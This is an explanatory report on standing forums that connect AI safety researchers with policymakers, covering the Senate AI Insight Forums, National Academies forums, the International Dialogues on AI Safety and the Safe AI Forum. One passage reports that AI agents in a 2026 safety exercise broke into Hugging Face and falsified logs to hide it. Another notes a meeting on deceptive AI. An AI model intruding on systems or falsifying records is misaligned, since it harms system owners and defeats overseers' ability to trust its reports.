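# Standing forums linking AI safety researchers with policymakers

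## What a standing forum is, and why AI safety is a difficult field for one

A standing forum meets regularly, with continuing members or a permanent host, to connect people who produce research with people who use it. The producers are mostly scientists and analysts, and the users are officials, legislators and regulators who want research to help them make a decision. Such forums are new in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Health and environmental policy have had them for decades, and much of the practical knowledge about running one comes from those fields.

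A standing forum is defined mainly by its continuity. The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, used this criterion to classify its own meetings in *The Power of Convening* (2005). Its forums and roundtables brought a community together for a long-term dialogue, while its workshops and summits were one-time events. The Institute expected regular, unofficial meetings on neutral ground to make people franker with each other, but it was describing its own product and offered no measurement. In practice, a summit can have the same guests and agenda as a forum, but after it closes nobody has the job of answering follow-up questions.

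An advisory committee, like a standing forum, may sit for years. Officials usually appoint a committee to answer a question, and it adopts findings or recommendations as its own, which is known as consensus advice. Many forums only convene, or bring people together to exchange views, and the US National Academies bar their forums from making recommendations. The distinction is not strict, because some forums do publish agreed advice. But in a forum, the people who use the research take part in the discussion instead of just waiting for the document.

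Lobby groups meet officials regularly, but their members share an interest and pay the group to advance it. A forum that depends on one industry's money can gradually start to act like a lobby group. An academic conference takes place every year and often has a permanent host, but researchers choose its papers for other researchers, and officials attend as audience members.

### The Senate AI Insight Forums

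The US Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023 had powerful hosts and well-known guests, but they stopped after four months. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young hosted nine closed sessions between September and December. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests across the sessions. Before the first one, Axios (2023) reported that only the four hosts would question the speakers, and that other senators could attend but not speak.

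*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is the best record of who attended. More than 65 senators came to the opening session, where the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Only two senators joined the hosts at the eighth session, which covered the risks of AI and was the closest to AI safety. Schumer later said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that over 70 senators had attended at least one forum. Compared with the attendance at the opening session, this total suggests that the last eight sessions reached few senators who had missed the first.

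Most of the guests also changed from session to session, so there was no continuing membership. Miller counted only two speakers who came more than once, which is probably a little low, since press lists for the first session include two men who also spoke at the ninth. Time was short as well. The fourth session gave sixteen guests two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke.

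In May 2024 the hosts published a roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It asked Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year and left most of the lawmaking to the Senate's committees. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* said it made few calls for specific regulation. Schumer hoped for laws by the end of the year. Congress had passed no broad AI law when the roadmap came out, as FedScoop noted, and it still had not when its term ended in January 2025. Schumer ceased to be majority leader that month.

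The senators credited the $32 billion figure to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had reported in 2021. Participants at the second session had also asked for "at a minimum $32 billion", according to Axios (2023). The forums did not produce the figure, but they may have helped it win support from both parties. They may also have taught the senators who attended a good deal, though this is harder to trace. By 2025, there was no forum where a senator could check whether the answers given in December 2023 still held.

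### Boundary organisations and usable knowledge

Research on environmental policy has a name for bodies built to last between science and politics. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, set out three criteria for a boundary organisation:

- It gives both sides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to make and use "boundary objects". These are things that each side can use for its own purposes, such as a forecast that a climate scientist studies and a water manager plans by.
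- People from both sides take part, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- It has separate lines of accountability to science and to politics.

The last criterion, accountability to both sides, matters most. American farm advisers meet it. A state college employs the county adviser, and an elected local committee can recommend hiring or firing that person, so an adviser who neglects either the scientists or the farmers risks losing the job. The Senate forums brought both sides together, but the staff who ran them answered only to senators.

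Being accountable to two sides does not always protect an organisation. The Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for the US Congress, answered to both Democrats and Republicans and had a reputation for neutrality, but Congress closed it in 1995, mainly as a symbolic spending cut. The idea that such organisations help useful knowledge spread also remained a hypothesis, and Guston and colleagues called the workshop a plausibility probe.

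In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) named three qualities that make knowledge useful. Information is salient if it is relevant to a decision somebody faces and arrives in time. It is credible if people judge it scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate if they see the process behind it as unbiased and fair to their concerns. All three are judgements by an audience, so a state geologist can find a study credible while a farmer considers it worthless because he thinks the geologist has never seen his land.

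On this account, people can ignore work that falls below a threshold on any one of these qualities, and raising one quality can lower another. Plant breeders in international crop research kept farmers out of their programmes because they feared that involving farmers would make field trials impossible to standardise. The science stayed credible, but it lost salience because the crops often lacked the taste and storage life that farmers wanted and did not suit local conditions. It also lost legitimacy because farmers had no say. The international maize and wheat centre has since tried breeding with farmers, though it was too early for Cash and colleagues to judge the results.

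A forum faces the same problem whenever it lets officials set the agenda, because the questions become more relevant but the answers may start to look political. The qualities can also improve together. On Pacific islands, forecasters who used local managers' rainfall and streamflow data produced forecasts that were more relevant and easier to believe. The group repeated its main claim in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). The original evidence is a literature review, workshops with practitioners and comparative case studies on water, climate, crops and fisheries. It supports using the three qualities as a checklist but, as the researchers said, gives no formula for balancing them.

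### The choices behind a forum

Whether a forum can keep that balance depends on seven choices made by the people who set it up. This report uses those choices to describe every case, and the table applies them to the Senate series. A secretariat is the paid staff who set agendas, prepare papers, recruit members and follow up between meetings. A common confidentiality rule is the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who was there.

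| Choice | What to ask | Senate AI Insight Forums |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Who calls the meetings, and who could end them? | Four senators, led by the majority leader |
| Members | Who attends, and do they come back? | Invited guests, nearly all new each time; all senators welcome |
| Funding | Who pays, and for how long? | Senate premises and staff time, for one series |
| Staff | Is there a secretariat? | The senators' own staff |
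| Confidentiality | What may people repeat? | Closed sessions, but with public guest lists and statements; many guests spoke to reporters |
| Output | What does the forum publish? | Written statements and a roadmap |
| Follow-up | Who acts on it, and who checks? | Senate committees; no later session to check |

*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists written statements from fifteen of the seventeen guests at the session on risk, including the representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI. These statements have some value because anyone can compare what the companies told senators with what they did afterwards, which a purely private meeting would not allow.

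### What makes AI safety hard

AI safety forums have fewer methods that most specialists accept than forums on water or crops do. Chatham House, in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), found no global consensus on what AI safety is, how to benchmark it or how to achieve it. It also noted that general-purpose systems are difficult to test thoroughly because they are so complex.

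At the eighth Senate forum, Schumer asked each guest to state, in thirty seconds or less, a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. A number of guests answered zero, Miller reported, while Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies extreme AI risk, put it in double digits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question, saying that the outcome depends on what people decide. The farmers and water managers of south-west Nebraska, by contrast, could use a shared computer model to estimate what a cap on pumping would do to their aquifer. They might dislike the result, but they could argue over the same model, whereas the senators had only the guests' guesses.

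The Nebraska collaboration began in the 1970s and improved its models over decades while the aquifer changed slowly, but AI systems change within months. On the day he presented the roadmap, Schumer said that a new ChatGPT model had come out that week, and that it could read facial expressions and translate speech as people talked. The experts who informed the roadmap had spoken five to eight months earlier and could not have tested the model. A forum that meets twice a year and needs three months to publish a paper will often describe systems that companies have already replaced. Publishing faster would help with salience, but would leave less time for peer review, which credibility usually depends on.

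Another difficulty is that people who have built and tested the leading AI systems are likely to work for a company or to have recently left one. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put industry's share of the notable AI models released in 2024 at nearly 90 per cent, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, though safety research may be spread more widely than model development. The Senate's guest lists partly reflected this concentration in industry. Industry supplied 44 of the first 108 guests and about 60 per cent of those at the opening session, by Miller's count, compared with fourteen academics across the first six sessions.

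Russell thought financial interests mattered. He said that the guests who put the risk at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the answer. This is one participant's impression, without a published tally, and Russell had taken a public position himself by signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The belief could also come before the financial interest, since people who think AI is safe are more willing to invest in it or work on it. A forum cannot settle which explanation is right for each member, but it can make members declare their interests so that listeners can decide how much to discount their views.

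Declarations do not help with evidence that only the companies hold. At the Senate's seventh forum Jon Schleuss, president of a journalists' union, complained that outsiders could not tell how much news content the companies had used to train their models, because the companies did not disclose it. Security incidents raise the same problem with higher stakes. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described how a group that it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The company had detected the activity, investigated it and made the attribution itself. Some security researchers objected that the report lacked the technical traces others would need to check it. When the House Committee on Homeland Security wanted to know more, it asked Anthropic's chief executive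 to testify. The account may well be accurate, and Anthropic could have chosen not to publish it, but legislators had little other evidence to compare it with.

A forum that excludes AI companies loses much of the evidence, but including them invites doubts about its fairness. American air pollution regulators faced a similar problem in the late 1970s. Congress had required carmakers to prove that their products did not threaten public health, but the Environmental Protection Agency did not trust the carmakers' research. The solution was the Health Effects Institute, which Guston and colleagues treated as a candidate boundary organisation. The agency and the industry each paid about $3 million of its $6 million budget and approved appointments to an independent board. The board chose the scientists, and a separate committee published its critique alongside each study.

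In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences judged the Institute's research to be of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. That weakness would do more harm in AI safety, where results go out of date within months. The Institute also had easier access to its subject from the start, because any laboratory can buy a car and measure its exhaust. Outside researchers can examine an unreleased AI model only if the company that built it gives them access.

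## The forums and roundtables of the US National Academies

The National Academy of Sciences, which reviewed the Health Effects Institute in 1993, also hosts standing forums with the academies of engineering and medicine. The three call themselves the National Academies, a private non-profit institution that works under a charter Abraham Lincoln signed in 1863. Their best-known product is the consensus study, in which a temporary committee of experts answers a question, often for a federal agency, and publishes recommendations. Their forums, some of which are called roundtables, bring together officials, company executives, academics and consumer advocates several times a year but do not issue recommendations.

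### How a forum starts and who joins it

Several forums began as follow-ups to studies. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine report described major problems in how the United States detected and managed infectious disease outbreaks, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote a national strategy in response. According to the Institute of Medicine, the agency and a federal research institute then asked for a forum to keep discussing the subject. The Institute of Medicine's *Convening and Collaborating* (2009) dates this forum, now called the Forum on Microbial Threats, to 1996. It also traces the Roundtable on Health Literacy, created in 2004, to a report on how many American adults struggle to understand health information. A study committee disbands once it has published, so a forum is one way to keep people working on its subject.

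A forum can also start with a sponsor. The National Academies offer sponsors several types of activity, including roundtables, forums, consensus studies, workshops and rapid expert consultations. One of the Academies' permanent boards usually takes charge of a new forum or roundtable. The Food and Nutrition Board set up the Food Forum in 1993, and the Board on Health Sciences Policy created the Forum on Drug Discovery, Development, and Translation in 2005.

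Staff then look for members. In spring 2026 the National Academies' *Food Forum Call for Experts* asked the public to suggest people for about five open seats on the forum, which has roughly 25 volunteer experts. Staff wanted people who knew about food economics, nutrition, production, safety and marketing.

Sponsors can join more easily. A National Academies profile of the drug forum at the end of 2014 lists 24 sponsors and 38 members, and 23 of the sponsors had a representative among the members. All nine drug companies that paid had a seat, and an Amgen executive co-chaired the forum. Drug and biotechnology companies held ten of the 38 places, universities nine and federal agencies seven, while most of the others went to charities, patient groups and foundations. Janet Woodcock of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose centre approved new medicines, therefore met regularly with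 executives who needed its approval. The overlap between sponsors and members is too complete to be a coincidence, and anyone who copies this model can expect sponsorship to come with a seat.

### A year in the life of a forum

According to the grant database Grantome, the Academies founded the Forum on Neuroscience and Nervous System Disorders in 2006. Its members meet two or three times a year to discuss matters of common interest. The forum also hosts two to four public workshops each year and may commission papers. Its past subjects include animal models for research on the brain and the effect of American and European rules on animal experiments. The FDA supported it with a conference grant for a project that ran from July 2015 to July 2020.

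The drug forum kept a similar pace for a decade. It numbered its October 2015 meeting as the thirty-second, or about three a year since it began. Members who heard a doubtful claim at one meeting could ask about it again a few months later, unlike the guests at the Senate's AI Insight Forums.

This rhythm depends on paid staff. At the end of 2014 the drug forum had a director, two programme officers, an associate programme officer and an assistant. The Food Forum lists a lead and three colleagues. Staff find members and speakers and turn a general interest into a meeting with an agenda. Members chose the topics on at least one roundtable, which covered the medical use of genomic research.

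The forum chooses a topic for a workshop, and the Academies appoint a planning committee to design the programme and invite speakers. After the event, a rapporteur writes a summary of what people said, which the Academies publish. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence at the Nexus of Collaboration, Competition, and Change* describes one such workshop, which a planning committee organised for a roundtable of government, university and industry leaders. A rapporteur was to write a short "proceedings in brief" afterwards. The speakers do not have to agree on the text, because one named person writes it.

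### Why forums may not make recommendations

According to the National Academies' *Food Forum* page, forums cannot give advice or recommendations to any government agency or other organisation, and their publications should reflect the range of opinions participants expressed. Study committees can give advice and recommendations.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the groups that federal agencies set up or use to get advice. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) requires an agency that wants to create such a group on its own authority to give notice in the Federal Register and show that the group is in the public interest. Congress also expects a fair balance of viewpoints. The Act's definition of an advisory committee excludes committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, so these general requirements don't apply to them.

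The National Academy of Sciences' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* explains that Congress added special requirements for the Academy to the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1997. Section 15 of the Act bars a federal agency from using advice that an Academy committee developed under an agreement with an agency, unless the Academy has followed certain procedures, including rules on who sits on the committee and what interests they may have. Federal regulations also require the Academy to choose the members itself. The public gets 20 days to comment on the nominees, and the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* page says that anyone can request a list of the written material that outsiders gave the committee.

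Under the Act, a forum may give advice, but a federal agency cannot use it unless the Academies have followed certain procedures, which they apply to study committees and not to forums. Most forums could hardly comply, because their members include officials of the agencies they would be advising and employees of companies with a stake in the answer. The Academies' own rule covers advice to anyone, whereas the Act covers only advice to federal agencies. The Academies may be protecting the reputation of their studies, which would suffer if readers mistook a discussion among sponsors for a finding.

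| Choice | Forum or roundtable | Study committee |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | A board of the National Academies | The National Academies, often at the request of Congress or an agency |
| Members | Officials, companies, academics and advocates, who stay for years | Experts whom the Academies choose for one task |
| Funding | Usually many sponsors, public and private | Often one federal sponsor |
| Staff | A small permanent team | Staff for the length of the study |
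| Confidentiality | Members' meetings, plus public workshops | Some public hearings; list of outside documents on request |
| Output | Summaries of what individuals said | Agreed findings and recommendations |
| Follow-up | The forum can return to the subject | The committee breaks up; its sponsor decides what to do |

The rule makes it easier to attend because an FDA official can discuss a problem with food companies without committing the agency, and a company does not need its lawyers to negotiate every sentence of a joint statement. But readers of a summary may find ten opinions with no indication of which the evidence best supports. A minister or senator who has a week to decide will probably get more from a study.

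Forums also come close to making recommendations. In 2005 the Forum on Microbial Threats published a workshop summary on pandemic influenza that, in the Institute of Medicine's words, described a world "woefully unprepared". The National Cancer Policy Forum may develop policy options for others to consider, and according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Value of Collaboration* (2011), its activities often helped to plan formal studies. The neuroscience forum's grant record also allows for this but requires any such study to run independently of the forum. People who want an agreed answer therefore have to find a sponsor and wait for a second group to do the work.

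### What sponsors pay

Individual contributions vary widely. The FDA's grant to the neuroscience forum was $25,000 in its first year. The Blue Shield of California Foundation's *National Academy of Sciences* grant, made in August 2007, provided $550,000 to the Roundtable on Evidence-Based Medicine, which had opened the year before and included insurers among its members. Neither sum was a forum's whole budget. By comparison, a consensus study requested by Congress on the size of drug vials cost taxpayers $1.2 million.

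Most of these bodies take both public and private money. The drug forum's 24 sponsors were nine companies, six government bodies, seven charities and associations, and two private foundations. The Academies' forums have no fixed funding formula like the equal split at the Health Effects Institute, and a list of sponsors does not show who paid most. Having so many sponsors still gives a forum some protection, because no single company can easily threaten to close it by withdrawing.

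### The Food Forum and the Forum on Microbial Threats

Regulators and the companies they regulate both fund the Food Forum. Its 17 sponsors include the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, the main federal agencies with authority over food. Eight are food and drink companies, including Coca-Cola, Mars, Cargill and General Mills, and two more represent beef and dairy producers. Only two, the Center for Science in the Public Interest and the National Council on Aging, mainly represent consumers or the wider public. The rest are scientific societies and a heart charity.

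Companies therefore far outnumber consumer groups, but they have not kept awkward subjects off the programme. By 2005 the forum had discussed food allergies, tracing food through the supply chain and the industry's role in dealing with obesity. Later workshops covered nanotechnology in food and the safety of imports. A forum meant only to please its sponsors would probably have avoided obesity. But sponsors could have the most influence over which topics are never proposed, and published summaries would not show that.

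The Food Forum is the Academies' closest match for AI safety because it puts regulators, companies and critics in one group for years at a time. Companies have a reason to attend and cooperate because the FDA and the Department of Agriculture have legal powers over food. Officials in a young field like AI safety may lack such powers, and a forum whose officials cannot inspect or fine companies depends more on the companies' goodwill.

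The Forum on Microbial Threats has a different strength, which is that it already exists when a new threat appears. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) emerged in southern China in late 2002, spread in 2003, and killed nearly a tenth of the more than 8,000 people with probable infections. The forum held a workshop on the epidemic and published *Learning from SARS* in 2004. It did not need to recruit a group first, because its members already came from public health, medicine, drug companies, veterinary science and farming. By 2009 they also came from national security and plant pathology, and the forum had moved on to climate change and insect-borne diseases.

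Even so, the summary appeared after the virus had stopped spreading among people. It could help governments prepare for the next outbreak, the purpose given in its subtitle, but it came too late for anyone managing this one. AI forums will often publish too late to help with an incident, so a quick meeting of existing members may be more useful to officials than the publication that follows.

### The claims for the Clinical Research Roundtable

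The Clinical Research Roundtable, which ran from 2000 to 2005, has the most detailed record of results. It dealt with the research on patients that turns laboratory science into treatment. Its members described two points where this process stalled, one between the laboratory and the first studies on patients, and the other between those studies and everyday medical practice. The Institute of Medicine credits the roundtable with giving people who had rarely met a shared vocabulary for these problems.

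The roundtable published six workshop summaries. Its members wrote ten articles about the discussions, and 38 more appeared in various media. One article, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2003, presented some of the roundtable's findings. A Senate appropriations bill for 2005 cited the article, and so did the National Institutes of Health when it invited applications for small research grants.

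The Institute claimed larger effects too. It said the discussions helped to shape the Roadmap, the National Institutes of Health's plan for medical research, and were instrumental in a federal office's decision to stress training clinical investigators to protect research subjects. The boldest claim concerns Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare's managers published guidance on "coverage with evidence development", under which the programme can pay for a treatment on condition that somebody collects data on how well it works. The Institute said this guidance "was developed from" the roundtable's discussions.

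All of this comes from the host, which had an interest in showing future sponsors that forums work. Anyone can check a citation in a Senate bill, but it shows only that the drafters knew of the article and found it useful. They may have read it after deciding what to fund. The causal claim about Medicare is plausible because paying for treatment while collecting data directly addresses the second of the roundtable's two problems. But officials facing expensive treatments of uncertain value might have reached the same idea without the roundtable.

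The claim that the roundtable influenced Medicare's policy would be much stronger if Medicare's internal papers contained nothing like the policy before its officials attended, and used the roundtable's terms afterwards. An outside researcher could interview the officials about what else had influenced them. The researcher could also look for ideas that the roundtable discussed at length but no agency took up, since a list of successes gives no success rate. A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence still, and researchers have run such trials on other forms of contact with policymakers, but nobody can randomise a single national roundtable. The record of the Clinical Research Roundtable is enough to conclude that forums sometimes matter, but not to estimate how often.

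### Conflicts of interest

In December 2021 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, asked the Academies to tighten their rules on conflicts of interest. Its main example was the study of drug vials. Congress had wanted to know whether companies were overcharging by selling intravenous drugs in vials so large that patients paid for medicine they would throw away. The committee advised Congress not to make the companies repay the cost of the waste. POGO found that seven of the committee's 14 members had present or past financial ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck while serving on the committee. The Academies had disclosed conflicts for two other members, whose appointments they considered unavoidable, so nine of the 14 had some tie.

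POGO objected to several features of the policy that the Academies had adopted that September:

- Financial assets worth less than $15,000 did not count as a conflict. A member could hold that much in each of any number of drug companies.
- Members had to declare relationships from the previous five years, but only current ones could disqualify them. POGO wanted ten years, with past ties disqualifying as well.
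- Experts who gave presentations to a committee did not have to declare anything.

POGO also wanted each report to disclose the money the Academies had received from interested companies. Industry ties do not prove that the committee's advice was wrong, and POGO's proposed ten-year ban would exclude many of the people who know an industry best. POGO partly accepted this and would have let the Academies make exceptions if they explained them publicly.

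The Academies had faced similar criticism before. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University and Tim Schwab of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch found that at least six of the 20 people behind a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the report left out. The Academies first called this an unfair rejection of "our tested and trusted conflict-of-interest policies", but a month later The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that their position had shifted. The Academies now state on their *Process* page that they keep full autonomy from sponsors and donors. The 2021 policy did change their practice, though POGO thought the change too small.

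These rules do not apply to roundtables and forums, as the National Academies' policy itself states. The National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* page lists separate policies for workshop planning committees and oversight bodies, but none written for a forum's own members. The exemption makes some sense. The Food Forum wants somebody from a food company precisely because that person has an interest in food regulation, and a rule that disqualified interested people would exclude the members it needs. Disclosure would not exclude anyone, so AI forums could adopt POGO's proposals on speakers and on the host's own income, which would suit a forum as well as a study.

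### Federal cuts since 2025 and work on AI

The Academies' finances were weak before Donald Trump returned to office. They ran deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023 (Wadman, 2025, *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*). The new administration then cancelled contracts that Chiang, writing for a biotechnology news site, valued at $40 million. In June 2025 the National Academies (2025) announced that most of the work of five programme divisions would move into two new centres, one for health and one for science and technology. They described the change as both the result of a year of planning and a response to changing federal budgets. *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm* (Mervis, 2025) reported that up to a fifth of the advisory boards, which set up the forums, might close.

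Zhang (2026) reports in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* that spending at the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. Spending on committee meetings and staff fell faster, by 14 per cent. The Council lost more than 50 federal contracts and reduced its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. A spokesperson warned that one year's spending is a poor measure of cancelled awards, because many awards last for several years. The National Academy of Sciences still ended 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million, thanks to higher dues, more donations and a hiring freeze.

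Zhang's figures do not separate forums from studies, so the harm to forums is hard to measure. It probably extends beyond the forums that federal agencies fund. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of the Academies' studies, told Zhang that staff shortages had also affected work funded largely by private donors. Forums share staff and boards with the Academies' other work, so a forum with secure sponsors can still lose the people who run it.

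A political dispute then put the rest of the federal money at risk. The Academies had helped to produce a reference manual on scientific evidence for judges, which included a chapter on climate science. Republican attorneys general accused the chapter's writers of siding with people who were suing oil companies. On 19 July 2026 Trump ordered the federal officials who handle suspension and debarment, which can shut an organisation out of federal contracts and grants, to investigate the Academies (Callen and Robbins, 2026, *Trump Debarment Threat Calls For Targeted Defense Plan*). *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reported in August that the Academies had taken the chapter off their website while they reviewed how it came about. They said the review concerned their procedures and not the validity of climate science. The dispute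 was still open at the end of September (Federal News Network, 2026, *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension and debarment system*).

The critics had some evidence for their complaints about procedure. Pielke, in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, describes emails released by investigators for a House committee. By his account, the Academies invited a lawyer whose firm represented cities and counties in climate lawsuits to write the chapter. The Federal Judicial Center, which published the manual with the Academies, removed him over a possible conflict of interest, but he kept helping with the draft. Pielke is a long-standing critic, and the chapter's two named authors reject the charge of bias against them. If the emails are as he describes, though, the Academies missed a conflict that their partner noticed. The threatened penalty went far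 beyond that mistake, since it would also have hit forums on food and brain disease that had no part in the manual. Any forum whose host gets most of its money from government contracts faces this risk.

The National Academies address AI through both study committees and convened discussions. Their *What's happening* page reports that one study committee urged the Department of Energy to develop large AI models for science. A workshop of government, university and industry leaders covered AI regulation, international cooperation and the effect on jobs. The National Academies' *Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change* describes the only standing forum on AI among these activities. The forum examines how AI could help to cut emissions and how much energy AI consumes. Google, Microsoft and IBM fund it with four philanthropic organisations, so companies that run large data centres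 are helping to fund a discussion of how data centres affect the climate.

None of these groups is a standing forum on AI safety, but the climate roundtable shows that the Academies can still start a forum on a contested AI question. Its list of sponsors includes no federal agency, so cancelled federal contracts cannot close it directly. But it also lacks an agency that pays to take part, as the FDA does in the Food Forum, and companies make up a larger share of its sponsors than they did at the drug forum.

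## Meetings of scientists: the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Singapore conference

The National Academies' forums deal mostly with American policy. But the United States and China both build leading AI systems, and a serious accident in one country could harm people in the other. Two series of meetings bring together scientists from these countries to discuss AI safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in 2023 as a private initiative. Since 2025, Singapore's government has hosted a larger conference that produces a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus.

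The International Dialogues are a Track II dialogue, an unofficial international meeting where participants speak for themselves rather than for their governments. Some participants still have close ties to officials. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected these ties to be more common among Chinese participants, because their government has more influence over universities and companies. The ties may limit what Chinese scientists can say, and their American colleagues may wonder whose opinion they are hearing. But scientists who advise ministers can also take ideas directly to them.

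### From Oxford to Shanghai

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, helped start the Dialogues. Its page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the first one, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, to 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit. The scientists asked governments to register the most capable models, track incidents and require independent audits. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

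In March 2024 the scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI development. They said no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This looks close to the red lines on cyberattacks and deception, but the scientists had no procedure for deciding whether a system had crossed a line, and nobody had that job.

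They had tried to fill this gap in Venice in September 2024, at a meeting mainly about enforcing the Beijing red lines. According to FAR.AI's post *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, participants spent the first half of the event writing a statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, who joined for the second half. The drafters were mostly computer scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Governance specialists, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also worked on the proposals.

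They made three proposals:

- Countries should prepare for emergencies together. Their AI safety authorities would agree on registering models, reporting incidents, setting "tripwires" that trigger action, and making contingency plans.
- Developers should have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before releasing any model above a set level of capability. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.
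- Researchers should develop ways for a state to verify what developers, and possibly other states, claim about safety. Many different governments and philanthropists should pay for this work.

The full statement appeared as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* in Noema, a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. It proposed an international body to coordinate the national authorities and suggested that countries could enforce common standards by closing their markets to developers who broke them.

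Writing the statement first let the scientists settle what they believed before anyone asked whether it was politically convenient, which probably helped the statement's credibility. But the policy experts arrived too late to say which questions they most needed answered. Former leaders can speak more freely than serving ones, but they cannot commit a government to anything. A forum that wants officials to use its work could keep the scientists' drafting session and ask the officials for their questions a few months beforehand.

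The fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The scientists again asked developers to show that their systems were safe before release. They also wanted red lines that countries could verify and more research on systems that are safe by design. IDAIS calls this meeting the latest in the series. The Dialogues received a new grant in 2026, so the work has probably continued, but the grant does not show that a fifth meeting took place.

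The Dialogues have more continuity than the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, since the Venice group worked on a problem that the Beijing group had left open. Their four statements also give consensus advice, whereas the Academies' forums may not make recommendations. However, no government asked for this advice, and none has to reply to it.

### The Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit that began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, hosts the Dialogues. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Forum after working with FAR.AI on the Oxford meeting. FAR.AI acted as its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that provides legal status and handles the money for a project that is not yet a charity itself. This let the Dialogues start before the Forum's own charity paperwork was complete.

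FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the Safe AI Forum had become fully independent, though its events page dates the separation to the second half of 2024. The two organisations are still close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the Safe AI Forum's board in a personal capacity. This is a milder conflict of interest than a seat for an AI company would be, because FAR.AI does not sell AI models. But FAR.AI and many of the scientists who signed the statements work in a field that would gain if governments followed the Venice group's advice to fund more safety research.

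The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants from the foundation, an American charity. It gave $300,000 for the Dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for core support, which pays for an organisation's running costs instead of a single event or report. Neither grant came from an AI company or a government, which would have interests of their own in the discussions.

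Each grant lasted only 12 months, however, and the second was half the size of the first. The Safe AI Forum may have other donors who make up the difference. But Track II work depends on people expecting to meet again, and staff who must find new money every year cannot easily promise a scientist in Beijing that the group will still be meeting in three years.

### Advice on running a Track II dialogue

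Guest, Aird and Heide published their guide on 31 October 2023, the date FAR.AI gives for the Oxford meeting, which was too early to include results. Heide had helped develop that meeting and later co-founded its host, so the guide explains how people close to the Dialogues thought they should work and is not an independent evaluation. The three based their advice on similar past events, handbooks on Track II diplomacy, and their own experience of AI governance. They described their search for past events as non-systematic and said they had little experience of AI safety dialogues. The handbooks mainly deal with violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country.

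Much of the advice is about trust. Guest and colleagues recommended meals and other social events, and joint work on technical questions, because these questions are more likely than political ones to have a right answer. They also wanted everyone to understand how little influence some participants have over their employers. If a company scientist speaks in favour of outside audits and the company then refuses one, colleagues who thought she could decide the matter may feel that she deceived them.

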